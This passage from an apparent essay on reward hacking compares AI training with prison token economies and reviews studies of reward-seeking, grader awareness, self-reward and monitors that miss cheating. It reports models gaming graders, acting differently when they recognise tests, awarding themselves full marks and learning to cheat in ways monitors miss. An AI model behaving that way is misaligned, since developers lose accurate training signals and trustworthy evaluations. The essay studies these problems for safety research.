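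Variety could matter because it leaves less practice for each task-specific skill. Suppose developers run 10,000 practice attempts. If they divide them evenly among ten tasks, a skill useful for only one task can improve over 1,000 attempts. With 1,000 tasks, it gets only ten. The habit of working out what the grader wants could improve over all 10,000 either way. Similarly, a prisoner who stays in one cellblock can learn to fold blankets properly, while one who moves every week may do better by learning to work out what each officer wants.

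*Physics of RL* presents a simplified mathematical model of the idea. Each attempt at a task uses either reward-seeking or a skill specific to that task. Practice improves both, and training makes the more successful approach more common. Some of the improvement carries over to similar tasks. In the simulations, reward-seeking becomes dominant once there are enough different tasks, provided that it starts with an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills. The rarer it is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be.

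The conclusion depends heavily on those conditions, and the essay calls some of its assumptions unrealistic. For example, it assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help a reward-seeking model at that task. A reader pointed out that arithmetic skill also carries over well, though it is not reward-seeking. Varied training may therefore favour general competence, which developers would want, as much as attention to the grader.

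### How a model differs from a prisoner

The men at Draper made their beds for tokens, and most of the improvement disappeared within weeks after the tokens stopped. Training changes the numerical settings inside a model, so the behavior it strengthens can continue after scoring stops. Developers can therefore hope for lasting habits, which Milan and colleagues never expected to produce, but bad habits can last too. A prisoner has no reason to dodge a time clock once it is gone, but a model may keep using a shortcut that is no longer rewarded.

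A model can also learn from reward without wanting it. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward strengthens certain behaviour in a model without necessarily becoming its goal. Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can reliably earn high rewards without representing reward. The men who slipped past the clock could explain their calculation, and the researchers stopped most of the trips by changing what the men stood to gain. A model that repeats a shortcut out of something like habit has made no such calculation, so announcing a heavier fine would not affect it, though further training might.

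Some models do seem to take account of the grader. The late version of o3 changed its behavior when given new information about what the grader rewarded, much as a person responds to a new price list. The comparison with token economies fits models like this better than it fits habitual shortcuts.

Developers also have more control over a model than any prison had over its inmates. They can make identical copies, give them opposite beliefs and compare them, as Højmark and colleagues did. They can restore an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. They can also monitor a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned grading.

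AI developers may also be able to remove some of what a model has learned, whereas Milan and colleagues could not make the men forget how rarely the staff checked the clock. Hu and colleagues directed the learning from detected cheating into a separate set of the model's parameters and deleted those parameters after training. This could also prevent cheating that the monitors had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used small models and simple monitors, so the method may not work as well on large models.

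These advantages depend on tests that show how the model behaves outside them. Højmark and colleagues found cases where a model recognised that it was being tested and chose the side it thought the testers favoured. The researchers at Draper had a similar worry when they decided not to compare the officer's scores with and without a second inspector.

### When the model is more skilled than the grader

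A model may write a long program or a mathematical argument that its grader cannot follow. Few patients or prisoners had this advantage over the people who judged their work. An attendant at Anna, for example, could judge a made bed at least as well as the patient who had made it. The nearest human case is perhaps that of the Romanian prison committees, whose members had to review scientific books on subjects they may not have known.

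If a reward scheme works less well as its recipients gain power, a more capable model facing the same grader should earn more false rewards, and the grader should catch a smaller share of its cheating. Developers could then detect less cheating even as the grader rewards more of it. Suppose a weak model cheats on 10% of attempts and the grader catches 80% of that cheating, so it detects cheating on 8% of all attempts and rewards it on 2%. If a stronger model cheats on 20% of attempts and the grader catches only 30% of that cheating, detected cheating falls to 6% of all attempts while rewarded cheating rises to 14%.

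Some current evidence fits this prediction. Hu and colleagues report that cheating has become more sophisticated and varied as models have become more capable. They also warn that penalising whatever a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that is useful early in training may stop being useful later. In a June 2026 evaluation cited by Højmark and colleagues, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. But models differ in their training as well as their skill, so comparing them cannot show that greater skill caused the extra cheating.

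Weak models also exploit flaws in their rewards. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four kinds of training task with deliberate loopholes, one of them involving self-evaluation, and reports that models often learned to exploit them. In a toy project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) had a small model choose its own rewards, much like the pupils who scored themselves. In one of the 60 runs, the model wrote in its answers that they were complete and deserved full marks, although training had not directly rewarded it for choosing higher numbers. A model does not need to be cleverer than its grader to exploit scoring this loose, which favours the design explanation.

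Rosu and Wang's work offers some evidence that decline is not inevitable. Their small auditor matched a larger model after training, so developers may be able to improve graders as they improve the models being graded. But the auditor itself cheated early on, which shows that it needs supervision too. It could also be too harsh, as the unsupervised technicians at Shelby were, which is why its training on innocent models mattered.

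The experiments on o3 cannot separate the effect of a model's skill from the effect of its experience of being graded, because both increased during the run. A clearer test would train models of different ability for the same length of time against one unchanging grader. Experts would then inspect a random sample of the work the grader passed.
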